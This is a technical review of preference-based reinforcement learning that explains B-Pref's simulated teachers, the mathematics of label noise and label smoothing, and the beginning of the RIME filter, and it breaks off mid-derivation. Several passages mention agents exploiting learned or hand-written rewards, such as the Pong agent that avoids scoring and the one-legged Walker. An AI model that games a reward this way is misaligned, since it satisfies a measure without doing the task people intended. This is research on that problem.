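# Benchmarking preference-based reinforcement learning on Meta-World and DM Control with simulated labelling errors

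## How an agent learns from comparisons, and why the teacher is simulated

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the sum of these rewards. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward, which can take a lot of engineering for a task such as making a robot arm hammer a screw into a wall, and agents often find ways to collect reward that the designer did not intend. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written function with a neural network. A teacher compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The network learns from many such choices to assign rewards, and the agent trains on these rewards.

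Because people answer slowly, most researchers who develop these methods replace the human teacher with a program. The program compares the clips using the simulator's own reward, and in much of the later work it also gives some wrong answers on purpose to imitate human error. The usual test beds are two collections of simulated tasks: Meta-World, in which a robot arm handles objects, and the DeepMind Control Suite (DM Control), in which mostly simulated bodies learn to walk or run. It is still unclear whether a method that copes with a program's errors would also cope with a person's, and how far two papers that use the same tasks have measured the same thing.

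### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the loop the form that later work kept:

1. The agent acts in the simulator, which yields a record of states and actions.
2. The training program draws pairs of segments from this record. A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions, usually 25 or 50 steps. A pair put to a teacher is a query.
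3. The teacher (a person, a program or a vision-language model) answers each query. The label is (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Some teachers may also decline to compare.
4. A neural network, the reward model, learns to reproduce the labels collected so far.
5. The agent trains to maximise the reward model's output, and the loop starts again with its changed behaviour.

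The agent never receives the ground-truth reward, the one the simulator's designers wrote.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, sets a feedback budget, which is the total number of labels a method may request in one training run. One setting for a walking task allows 100 queries every 20,000 steps, up to a budget of 1,000. One setting for the robot arm allows 50 queries every 5,000 steps, up to a budget of 10,000, which makes 200 rounds of the loop.

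Collecting labels repeatedly during training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent optimized that part. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring, and played the same rally over and over.

The choice of pairs matters too, though less consistently. The program can pick pairs at random, train several reward models and pick the pairs on which they disagree most, or pick the pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is closest to 50/50. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found in *PEBBLE* that both alternatives to random selection did better than it on a four-legged robot but gave no improvement on two simpler bodies.

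### From choices to a reward

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Write R(A) for the reward model's outputs summed over all steps of segment A. The probability that the teacher prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labels:

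loss = −[ y(A) · log P(A over B) + y(B) · log P(B over A) ],

where y(A) and y(B) are the two numbers in the label.

Suppose each segment has 50 steps, and the reward model gives A an average of 0.04 per step and B an average of 0.02. The sums are 2 and 1, so P(A over B) = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73. If the teacher picks A, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the teacher picks B, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training lowers A's sum and raises B's, eventually making B's larger.

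If the model becomes more confident, with sums of 5 and 1, the probability rises to 0.98. The loss is then 0.02 for a label favouring A and 4.02 for a label favouring B. The gradient, which determines how strongly a label changes the network's weights, is about 55 times as large for B as for A. A mistaken label therefore does the most damage on a pair that the network has already learned to rank correctly.

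Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which replaces P with 0.9 · P + 0.05 and keeps the loss on any single label below about 3. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate, even when one segment is far better. Lee and colleagues fitted PEBBLE's reward model without this adjustment.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not affect the results of these formulas, because the segments have equal length and the constant cancels. Comparisons therefore determine which behaviour earns more reward, but not the overall reward level. In PEBBLE, each reward network outputs a value between −1 and 1 regardless of the scale of the true reward. The raw values of the learned reward are therefore a poor measure of how well the agent performs the task, so researchers use the simulator to measure performance.

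### PEBBLE

Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from experience the current version of the agent has just produced. These algorithms work even when the reward keeps changing, as a learned reward does, but they need a lot of fresh experience. PEBBLE made three changes, and most later methods build on it.

An untrained agent moves at random, and a teacher who compares two clips of random movement conveys very little. PEBBLE's agent therefore spends its first 10,000 steps exploring without any labels. Its reward during this phase is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states it has recorded. This favours states unlike those it has already seen, so by the first query the agent has a variety of movements to show the teacher.

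The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that keeps all past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. SAC trains two kinds of network, a critic and an actor. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γV(s′), where r is the stored reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the critic's estimate of future reward from s′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 (0.99 here). The actor, or policy, is trained to favour actions with high Q-values, with a bonus for keeping some randomness.

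The stored r causes the difficulty because it came from the reward model as it was when the agent took the step, and the model has changed since. PEBBLE's third change is to recompute every stored reward after each update of the reward model. The PEBBLE paper calls this relabelling, but it changes only the rewards in the buffer and leaves the teacher's labels as they are.

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of PEBBLE separately on the four-legged robot with 1,400 queries. Relabelling alone improved performance considerably, and exploration improved both the speed of learning and the final level. On three DM Control tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched SAC trained directly on the ground-truth reward. Their version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 queries, fell short of its counterpart trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks, but it used far more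 labels, up to 10,000 on the easier tasks and up to 50,000 on two others.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built *RIME* on PEBBLE and compared it with PEBBLE and three of PEBBLE's descendants, SURF, RUNE and MRN. Much of the evidence on labelling errors therefore concerns variations on a single design.

### The tasks and their scores

Six tasks recur, three from each collection.

| Task | Collection | What the agent has to do | Score |
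|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | DM Control | Keep a two-legged body upright and move it forward | Return, 0 to 1,000 |
| Cheetah-run | DM Control | Run forward as fast as possible, up to 10 metres per second | Return, 0 to 1,000 |
| Quadruped-walk | DM Control | Walk on four legs at a target speed while upright | Return, 0 to 1,000 |
| Button Press | Meta-World | Press a button that starts at a random position | Success rate |
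| Sweep Into | Meta-World | Sweep a ball from a random position into a hole | Success rate |
| Hammer | Meta-World | Hammer a screw into a wall; both start at random positions | Success rate |

In DM Control, nearly every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step and has a test episode of 1,000 steps (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, *DeepMind Control Suite*, 2018), so the return, the ground-truth reward summed over an episode, lies between 0 and 1,000. *dm_control* (2020), which describes the later software, keeps this convention. The Cheetah's reward is its forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, limited to between 0 and 1, so a steady 5 metres per second earns a return of 500. The Walker's reward combines terms for an upright torso, the torso's height and forward speed. For the Quadruped, which joined the suite after 2018, *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes the reward as uprightness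 multiplied by a term for forward speed, so a fast robot on its back earns little.

In these experiments the agent usually receives numbers from the simulator, such as joint angles and velocities, rather than camera images. The Cheetah's observation has 17 numbers and the Walker's has 24, and both take six control signals. The Quadruped has 78 observed numbers and 12 control signals, according to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026).

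Meta-World lacks such a common scale across papers because researchers have changed its reward functions over the years, and the PEBBLE paper already used new, normalised ones. The ground-truth reward is dense, giving partial credit for progress at each step, while the score is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the arm completes the task. DM Control uses the same reward function for labelling and scoring, but on Meta-World the scripted teacher labels by reward and the experimenter scores by success rate. An agent on Meta-World can therefore raise its summed reward without ever completing the task.

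Both collections are still in general use. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a paper on planning for control, tests on 39 tasks from DM Control and 50 from Meta-World.

Papers usually report SAC trained on the ground-truth reward as a reference. Lee and colleagues divide a method's average return by that of the same kind of learner trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two returns are equal. Cheng and colleagues treat SAC's score as an upper bound, but this is only a convention. With 1,400 error-free labels, Christiano and colleagues slightly outperformed training on the true reward in their robotics tasks, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

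A second, equally useful reference for judging robustness is the same method's score when every label is correct. Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE five times per task with an error-free teacher. It averaged a return of 877 on Walker-walk and succeeded on every Button Press trial. On Quadruped-walk it averaged 620, with a standard deviation of 194 between runs, and on Hammer it succeeded 37% of the time, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. A low Hammer score under wrong labels is hard to interpret without that 37% baseline.

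### Why a program answers the queries

A scripted teacher is a program that uses the simulator's reward to answer queries. An oracle teacher is a scripted teacher that always prefers the segment with the higher summed ground-truth reward.

The most obvious reason to simulate the teacher is speed. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds per query, and a run with hundreds or a few thousand queries took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On Button Press with many wrong labels, Cheng and colleagues allowed 20,000 labels per run and ran five preference-based methods ten times each. This comes to a million labels for one task at one error rate, which would take roughly 800 to 1,400 hours at the contractors' pace.

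Scripted teachers also make experiments repeatable. In the 2017 robotics experiments, each curve for scripted labels averages five runs, while each curve for human labels shows one. Progress on one robot was irregular because one contractor did not follow the labelling schedule. One run per task is not enough to distinguish such an accident from a property of the method. A scripted teacher answers on schedule and by a fixed rule, and an experimenter who adds errors knows their rate.

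The third reason to simulate the teacher is that it lets the experimenter score the agent. Nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head, as Lee and colleagues note in the B-Pref paper, so the experimenter can't measure the trained agent against it. When the labels come from a known function, the experimenter can compute exactly how much of that function the agent recovered.

This method measures agreement with the hand-written reward function, including its flaws. In the PEBBLE experiments, an agent trained on the Walker's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. An oracle teacher cannot penalize that gait, because its preferences depend only on the summed reward. After 200 queries to a human trainer (one of the paper's authors), the Walker used both legs.

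Early work relied mostly on error-free simulated teachers for its measurements. Lee and colleagues used one for all of PEBBLE's benchmark curves and used human trainers only for demonstrations, such as a leg wave or a backflip. Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated teachers, and on the robotics tasks human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. People did better only on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because they were told to favour an upright posture.

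A follow-up on video games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found that human and simulated teachers led to similar performance in most games, but human teachers led to clearly worse results in three. In one of those, Montezuma's Revenge, this was partly because the game is highly sensitive to labelling errors. Testing with an oracle teacher cannot reveal this sensitivity, because an oracle makes no errors. Lee and colleagues called it unrealistic to evaluate only with such teachers, and designed B-Pref's scripted teachers to make errors, skip queries and declare ties.

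## B-Pref: six scripted teachers

Lee and colleagues published B-Pref in November 2021. Its teachers all come from one short program, SimTeacher, which takes two segments and five settings and returns a label. One choice of settings gives an oracle teacher. Changing a single setting gives one of five imperfect teachers, each based on a guess that people choose inconsistently when two segments are close, make slips, decline to judge a pair of bad segments, call similar segments equal, or mostly remember how a segment ended.

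### How the program labels a query

SimTeacher works through four steps in a fixed order, and either of the first two can end the procedure.

1. It adds up the ground-truth reward over each segment. If even the larger sum is below a skip threshold, it discards the query.
2. If the two sums differ by less than an equality threshold, it returns the label (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, with a probability that depends on the two segments' rewards.
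4. With probability ε, it reverses that preference.

The probability in step 3 is

P(A over B) = exp(β · G(A)) / (exp(β · G(A)) + exp(β · G(B))),

where G(A) = Σ γ^(H−t) · r(t), summed over the steps t = 1 to H of segment A. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with two additions. The number β, which Lee and colleagues call the rationality constant, controls how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher G. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the choice becomes certain. The number γ gives less weight to earlier steps. The last step of a segment counts in full, the one before it counts γ times as much, the one before that γ² times, and so on. (SAC also has a discount factor called γ, but that one reduces the weight of future rewards and has nothing to do with the teacher.)

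The oracle teacher has infinite β, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds set to zero. With these settings, steps 1 and 2 never apply if rewards are not negative. On a task with penalties, the published procedure would discard every pair in which both reward sums were below zero, even for the oracle, so anyone who uses it on such a task has to change step 1.

The order of the steps matters when settings are combined. Steps 1 and 2 use unweighted sums, so γ does not affect whether the teacher skips a query or declares a tie. Step 4 only reverses a choice, so a tie remains a tie at any ε.

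### Thresholds that move with the agent

A fixed threshold would not carry over from one task to another, because tasks pay rewards on different scales. Lee and colleagues therefore tie the thresholds of the Skip and Equal teachers to the agent's current performance:

threshold = (H / T) × average return × 0.1

Here H is the number of steps in a segment, T is the number of steps in an episode, and the average return is the current policy's. Multiplying the return by H / T gives the reward that the policy earns in an average stretch of H steps, and the threshold is a tenth of this. A policy with an average return of 600 over 1,000 steps earns 30 in an average stretch of 50 steps, so the threshold is 3.

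With that threshold, Skip discards a pair only if both segments earn a total reward of less than 3, an average of less than 0.06 per step. On a walking task, these might be two clips of a robot lying on the ground. When discussing their results, Lee and colleagues describe Skip as dropping queries with "similar behaviors", but this fits Equal better, because Skip still answers a query about two similar segments if at least one reaches the threshold.

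Because the threshold moves, the same pair can receive different labels at different times. Suppose two 50-step segments have sums of 30 and 29. The Equal teacher prefers the first as long as the agent's average return is 200 or less, because the threshold is then at most 1. Above 200, it labels the pair a tie. Very early in training, the agent's return is almost zero, so both thresholds are close to zero and Skip and Equal behave almost like the oracle.

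### One query, six answers

In an example with two 50-step segments, the agent earns a reward of 0.6 at every step of segment A. In segment B, it earns 0.5 for each of the first 40 steps and 0.9 for each of the last 10. The unweighted sums are 30 for A and 29 for B. The agent's average return is 600 and an episode has 1,000 steps, so the threshold is 3.

| Teacher | Change from the oracle's settings | Answer |
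|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A with probability 0.73, otherwise B |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.9, otherwise B |
| Skip | Adaptive skip threshold | A |
| Equal | Adaptive equality threshold | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

For Stoc, short for stochastic, the probability is e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e²⁹), or about 0.73. It depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 2 and 1 would give the same result.

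Mistake makes the oracle's choice and then reverses it 10% of the time, even if A earned 45 and B earned 5. This is uniform noise, and Mistake is the only one of the six teachers whose error rate the experimenter sets directly. The appendix to the B-Pref paper gives the error rate as ε = 0, which would make Mistake identical to the oracle. This is evidently a slip, since the main text and the code that Lee and colleagues released both have 0.1. They do not explain why they chose 10%. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* gives mistake rates of 5% to 10% for its human annotators.

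The Skip teacher answers as the oracle does, because the larger sum, 30, is above the threshold of 3. The Equal teacher stops at the second step because the sums differ by only 1.

Myopic prefers B because it gives the most weight to the last steps. With γ = 0.9, the last 10 of the 50 steps get 65% of the total weight, and the first step gets less than 1% of the last step's weight. The weighted sum is 7.58 for B and 5.97 for A. Myopic has an infinite β, so it gives this answer every time, and repeating the query would not average out the error as it would with Stoc or Mistake.

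The Myopic teacher's label can differ from the oracle's only when the reward changes within a segment. If each segment has a constant reward per step, the weights multiply both sums by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Two clips of a steady walk at different speeds therefore get the right label. However, a clip in which the robot falls at the end may lose to one with a lower total reward in which it gets up at the end. The weighting also favours late steps less strongly on Meta-World, where segments have 25 steps. The last 10 steps carry 70% of the weight there, but they make up 40% of the segment, compared with 20% on DM Control.

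Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect, and they note that other researchers could combine several. A teacher with all the settings in the table at once would return a tie at step 2, because the plain sums differ by less than 3. If it reached step 3, it would pick B about 77% of the time after random choice and reversal, because its weighted sum is higher for B.

A combined teacher also makes it harder to trace an effect to its cause. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) train simulated robots to suit many users with different tastes, and compare oracle labels with a single condition they call "B-Pref noise". Their baseline trains a separate agent on each user's reward model. With 12 users and three runs, noise lowered the baseline's average user satisfaction from 0.341 to 0.311 when users differed in the speed they wanted from a running robot.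 On the corresponding task with a hopping robot, satisfaction rose from 0.250 to 0.309. With only one noise condition, we cannot tell whether ties, skipped queries or reversed labels produced either change.

The released B-Pref code calls Stoc the "Noisy teacher", although Mistake is just as noisy in the everyday sense. When a later paper mentions "noisy labels", readers have to check whether the labels came from β = 1 (Stoc) or ε = 0.1 (Mistake), because the two produce quite different errors.

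### What β = 1 means depends on the reward's units

Multiplying every reward in the example by ten, as if the designer had measured the same behaviour in different units, changes the sums to 300 and 290. Oracle, Mistake and Myopic answer as before because they use only the order of the sums. Skip and Equal do too, because their threshold scales with the average return, which has also grown tenfold.

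The difference between the sums is now 10, so Stoc's probability of wrongly choosing B falls from 27% to about 5 in 100,000, although the two clips have not changed. Lee and colleagues rescaled the thresholds to allow for different rewards but kept β at 1 for every task.

This makes Stoc hard to compare across the two simulators. In DM Control, the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and a segment has 50 steps. In Meta-World, a segment has 25 steps and the reward functions have changed. B-Pref's installation instructions use Meta-World's main development branch, so the reward scale depends on when it was installed. The table shows what β = 1 would mean for two segments that differ by 2% of the maximum reward at every step. The two Meta-World scales are hypothetical.

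| Simulator and reward per step | Steps in a segment | Difference in sums | Stoc's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM Control, 0 to 1 | 50 | 1 | 27% |
| Meta-World, if 0 to 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Meta-World, if 0 to 10 | 25 | 5 | 0.7% |

So β = 1 does not specify an amount of noise. If PEBBLE loses more of its score to Stoc on Sweep Into than on Walker-walk, the cause could be the robot arm or a larger share of wrong answers from Stoc. Reporting the share of Stoc's labels that contradict the oracle on each task would settle this, but Lee and colleagues do not report it. Dividing β by the reward of an average segment, which already sets the thresholds, would also solve the problem because the units would cancel.

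Stoc's error rate also changes during a run, while Mistake's stays constant. Early on, a Walker that can barely stand might earn 0.04 per step in one segment and 0.02 in another. The sums differ by only 1, and Stoc picks the wrong segment 27% of the time. Later the agent might earn 0.8 and 0.4 per step, which is still a ratio of two, but the sums differ by 20 and Stoc errs about twice in a billion queries. Stoc is therefore likely to make many of its errors at the start, when the reward model has few other labels to learn from.

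Skip and Equal have a different weakness, in that their answers depend on where the reward's zero lies. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of an episode leaves the ranking of behaviours and Stoc's probabilities unchanged. But it raises an average return of 600 to 1,600 and the threshold from 3 to 8, so the Equal teacher now declares a tie between segments whose sums differ by 5, where it used to choose one. A task that gives some reward just for staying upright will produce more ties than one that rewards only moving forward.

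In theory, Stoc is easier to learn from because its formula, with β = 1 and γ = 1, is the one that the reward model's loss assumes. Given enough labels, a network with a wide enough output range could recover the ground-truth reward from Stoc's answers, up to a constant per step. B-Pref's networks output values between −1 and 1, a range wide enough for DM Control but not for rewards from 0 to 10.

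No reward function can fit Mistake's answers exactly under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and Mistake answers correctly 90% of the time. Odds of 9 to 1 for both A over B and B over C imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of 0.99, but Mistake picks A over C only 90% of the time. Training the network therefore produces a compromise between these probabilities. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the network no information about the type or degree of the teacher's errors.

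### The 2021 experiment

Lee and colleagues ran two methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, with all six teachers on four tasks: Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk from DM Control, and Button Press and Sweep Into from Meta-World. PrefPPO is their own version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. It uses a newer on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Because PPO is on-policy, PrefPPO has no store of old rewards to recompute.

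To make the comparison fair, B-Pref gave PrefPPO the same kind of label-free exploration phase that PEBBLE has, though PrefPPO's lasted 32,000 steps and PEBBLE's 10,000. Both methods picked the queries on which an ensemble of three reward networks disagreed most, and B-Pref tuned each method separately on each task, so the two methods differ mainly in their learning algorithm. The reference agents, SAC and PPO trained on the ground-truth reward, also began with the exploration phase.

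PEBBLE's feedback budget was 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labels on DM Control, spread over 10 rounds, and 10,000 or 20,000 on Meta-World, spread over 200 rounds. A larger budget therefore added queries to each round without lengthening the feedback period. At a 10% error rate, the Mistake teacher would reverse about 50 of the 500 labels in the smallest DM Control budget and about 2,000 of the 20,000 in the largest Meta-World budget.

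The score is the normalised return, the agent's average return as a fraction of what training on the ground-truth reward achieves. On Meta-World, Lee and colleagues used success rates in place of returns. They ran every condition ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This keeps one freak run from dominating the result, but it can also hide occasional failures. If eight runs score 0.9 and two score 0, the ordinary mean is 0.72 and the interquartile mean is 0.9. Wrong labels might well cause just such failures, so it helps that the supplement also plots ordinary means and medians. (Ten runs leave a good deal of uncertainty in any case, and the paper gives 95% confidence intervals.)

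PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most settings, with the largest margins on the robot arm. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, and often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues concluded that the field needed methods that could cope with wrong labels. They plotted the scores but did not tabulate them, so later authors can quote the direction of these effects more safely than their size.

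B-Pref's written discussion leaves Myopic out of both groups. Since Myopic errs only when the reward changes within a segment, its error rate must vary with the task and the agent's stage of training. A low score with Myopic would be hard to interpret without knowing that rate, and a high score might only mean that the agent moved steadily.

More surprisingly, Equal and Skip led to better agents than Oracle did on Quadruped. Oracle must choose even when two segments are practically the same, and the loss pushes the network to give them different reward sums. A tie pushes the network to give them equal sums, which is closer to the truth. This would explain Equal's advantage, though Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

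The explanation does not cover Skip, which still answers close queries and drops only pairs in which both segments earn little reward. In the published training procedure, each round gives the teacher a fixed number of queries and does not replace those it skips, so Skip provides at most as many labels as Oracle. Perhaps comparisons between two kinds of failure make the reward model fit details that stop mattering once the robot can walk. Whatever the reason, another teacher's labels can be more useful than an oracle's, and a method that scores higher with an imperfect teacher than with an oracle has not necessarily benefited from noise.

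These results cover two methods as they stood in 2021. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, used the same six teachers and again ran each condition ten times. They trained the reward model to predict the next state as well as the teacher's preferences, so that it could also learn from unlabelled experience. With 500 oracle labels on Quadruped-walk, they measured a normalised return of 0.56 for PEBBLE and 1.10 for both versions of their own method. Quadruped-walk was therefore still hard for PEBBLE even with perfect labels, which fits Lee and colleagues' remark that ties and skipped queries helped in hard environments.

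The two papers define normalised return differently. Metcalf and colleagues cite B-Pref for the measure, but their formula divides the preference-based agent's reward by the reference agent's at each point in training and then averages the ratios. B-Pref's main comparison uses performance at convergence. Suppose the preference-based agent's returns at four checkpoints are 0, 300, 600 and 900, while the reference agent's are 300, 600, 900 and 900. The ratio is 1 at the end of training but averages 0.54 over the four checkpoints.

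For example, Metcalf and colleagues report 0.66 for PEBBLE on Button Press with 10,000 oracle labels. That average includes the period before the arm learned the task, so it does not measure the fully trained agent's performance. Their formula also uses the ground-truth reward, whereas B-Pref counts successes on Meta-World.

### Which queries to ask

Lee and colleagues also used B-Pref to compare ways of choosing queries, with PEBBLE on the Quadruped. They tested random choice, the two rules based on the reward model's uncertainty (disagreement between networks, and predictions close to 50/50), and a rule based on coverage. The coverage rule treats each candidate pair as a point, made by joining the states of its two segments into one list of numbers, and selects points so that no candidate is far from a selected one. They also tested two hybrid rules, which shortlist pairs by uncertainty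 and then apply the coverage rule to the shortlist.

The uncertainty rules did best. Coverage took longer to compute than random choice and did no better, possibly because distance between states is a poor guide to what a teacher can tell the network. For example, a robot can lie on its back in many different positions, all equally useless for walking. B-Pref also notes a technical flaw in coverage, that joining the same two segments in the opposite order produces a different point.

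They then counted how often the Equal teacher declared a tie under each rule, with a budget of 2,000 queries. The uncertainty rules produced more ties than the others but still led to higher returns. The number of clear-cut choices a teacher makes is therefore a poor measure of how much the reward model learns, because easy queries get definite answers that the network could already predict.

The paper does not discuss how this affects Stoc. Pairs that Equal labels as ties have similar sums, and Stoc is most likely to mislabel them. Selecting uncertain pairs therefore probably raises Stoc's error rate, while Mistake's stays at 10% whichever pairs are selected. Two papers could use Stoc with β = 1 on the same version of the same task and still have different amounts of label noise, because one picks queries at random and the other picks them by disagreement.

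The timing of queries mattered less. Lee and colleagues compared an even schedule with one that started with twice as many queries per round and later decreased, and one that started with half as many and later increased. Neither gave a large gain in most environments, but the comparison used only the oracle teacher. With Stoc, a schedule with most of its queries early would collect more labels while rewards are small and the answers are closest to random.

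### Label smoothing

The B-Pref paper tests label smoothing as a remedy for wrong labels. Smoothing replaces each label y with 0.9 · y + 0.05, so that (1, 0) becomes (0.95, 0.05). The loss on a single pair is then smallest when the predicted probability is 0.95 rather than 1, which corresponds to sums that differ by about 2.9. Lee and colleagues tried this on Walker-walk with the Mistake teacher, 500 queries and five runs, and found only marginal gains.

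They describe the technique as following Christiano and colleagues, who used the same two numbers. But the 2017 method applied them to the network's prediction, replacing P with 0.9 · P + 0.05, and left the label unchanged. The two methods differ greatly on the labels that do the most harm. Suppose the reward model gives two segments sums of 5 and 1, in the correct order, and the teacher's label is reversed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the sums measures how strongly this label pushes the network in the wrong direction.

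| Training rule | Pull of the reversed label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.98 |
| Smoothed label, as in B-Pref | 0.93 |
| Adjusted prediction, as in the 2017 method | 0.24 |

Smoothing barely reduces the pull of a label that looks very unlikely. The 2017 adjustment removes about three quarters of it, because its formula treats such a label as probably the result of random answering and therefore weak evidence about the segments. B-Pref did not test the 2017 adjustment, so its negative result is not evidence against that method.

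Both versions also assume fewer errors than Mistake makes. A teacher who answers at random 10% of the time gets half of those answers right, so 0.9 and 0.05 correspond to an error rate of 5%. To match a 10% error rate, they would have to be 0.8 and 0.1. Even then, the correction would suit Mistake better than Stoc or Myopic, whose error rates change from one pair to the next.

Lee and colleagues suggested other ways to regularise the reward model, such as weight decay or deliberately flipping some labels during training, but left them for later work. With these methods, the reward model would still train on every label the teacher gave, whereas RIME tries to find and remove the reversed labels.

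## RIME: filtering randomly reversed labels

RIME filters the kind of error the Mistake teacher makes. Cheng and colleagues chose this teacher because they read B-Pref as showing that it did the most damage, and they expected a method that handled the hardest case to work on easier ones. Their list of B-Pref's noisy teachers leaves out Stoc, which Lee and colleagues had also found harmful.

Mistake became the standard test of robustness. Unlike Stoc, it lets an experimenter raise the error rate step by step and know that every method received the same share of wrong labels.

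### What uniform noise does to the labels

Let p be the probability that a teacher prefers segment A before any reversal. After reversals with probability ε, the label favours A in two cases. Either the teacher preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or the teacher preferred B and the label changed. The probability of a label for A is therefore

(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · p,

a formula that van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, use for two-way labels of any kind. Subtracting ½ from it leaves (1 − 2ε) · (p − ½). Uniform noise thus moves every preference towards a coin toss by the same factor. As long as ε is below 0.5, the segment that was more likely to win remains more likely to win.

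A weaker signal takes more labels to detect. If each label for A counts as +1 and each label for B as −1, reversing labels with probability ε multiplies their expected average by 1 − 2ε. The random error of an average over n labels stays at roughly 1/√n, so restoring the original ratio of signal to random error takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

| Error rate | Remaining signal, 1 − 2ε | Labels needed, relative to none reversed |
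|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound of this form for language models trained on preferences. The error bound is proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion for a much wider class of label errors. In its upper bounds, label errors change a constant factor but not how quickly the bound shrinks as data is added.

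Both results depend on a corrected loss that the methods in this literature don't use:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · loss(stated label) − ε · loss(opposite label) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random reversals, this loss equals the ordinary loss on the original label. However, the experimenter has to know or estimate ε, and individual labels produce larger gradients. For example, suppose the reward model scores two segments at 5 and 1, in the correct order, and ε = 0.3. A correct label pushes the scores further apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.77, compared with 0.02 under the ordinary loss, and a reversed label pushes them together with a gradient of magnitude 1.73. Over many labels, these effects almost cancel, leaving an average of 0.02, as correct labels alone would give under the ordinary loss, but they may not cancel over a few dozen labels.

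### Where the argument stops applying

PEBBLE and RIME train with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on small samples. The teacher rarely labels the same pair twice, so errors can average out only across pairs that the network treats as similar. The network also has far more weights than labels, so it can fit individual wrong labels.

The other difficulty is that a reward model can't represent every possible pattern of preferences, because it has to score a pair as R(A) − R(B), where each R is a sum over steps. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that a learner using the ordinary loss still reaches the right classification under uniform noise if it can choose any function of its input. For restricted learners, they cite Long and Servedio's proof that some data sets can be classified perfectly from clean labels by a linear model, but any non-zero rate of reversals makes logistic regression on them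 no better than guessing.

An invented example shows how this can happen to a reward model. The model has one weight for the distance a robot covers and one for the height of its torso, and the teacher cares only about distance. There are three kinds of queries.

| Share of queries | Better segment's lead in distance | Its lead in height | Fitted difference in reward, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
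| 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

With correct labels, the model can rank every pair correctly by ignoring height. With unlimited labels, 30% of them reversed, the ordinary loss is lowest when the weights are about 0.97 for distance and 1.70 for height. The fitted model prefers the worse segment in half of the queries. A large weight on distance would make the loss on the reversed labels in the first row very high, so training keeps that weight small and uses height to fit the second row, which worsens the fit to the third.

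A neural reward model is much more flexible than this and may avoid the problem. But the argument that the favoured segment stays favoured doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn to favour it.

### How RIME sorts labels

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE's reward-model training. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label to which a partly trained model gives a very low probability is more likely than others to be wrong. RIME measures this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a label marks one segment as preferred and the model gives that label probability P, the divergence equals the label's cross-entropy loss, −ln P, so a threshold on the divergence is also a threshold on P.

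Cheng and colleagues derive their threshold from an assumption about correct labels, that none of them has a loss above some number ρ:

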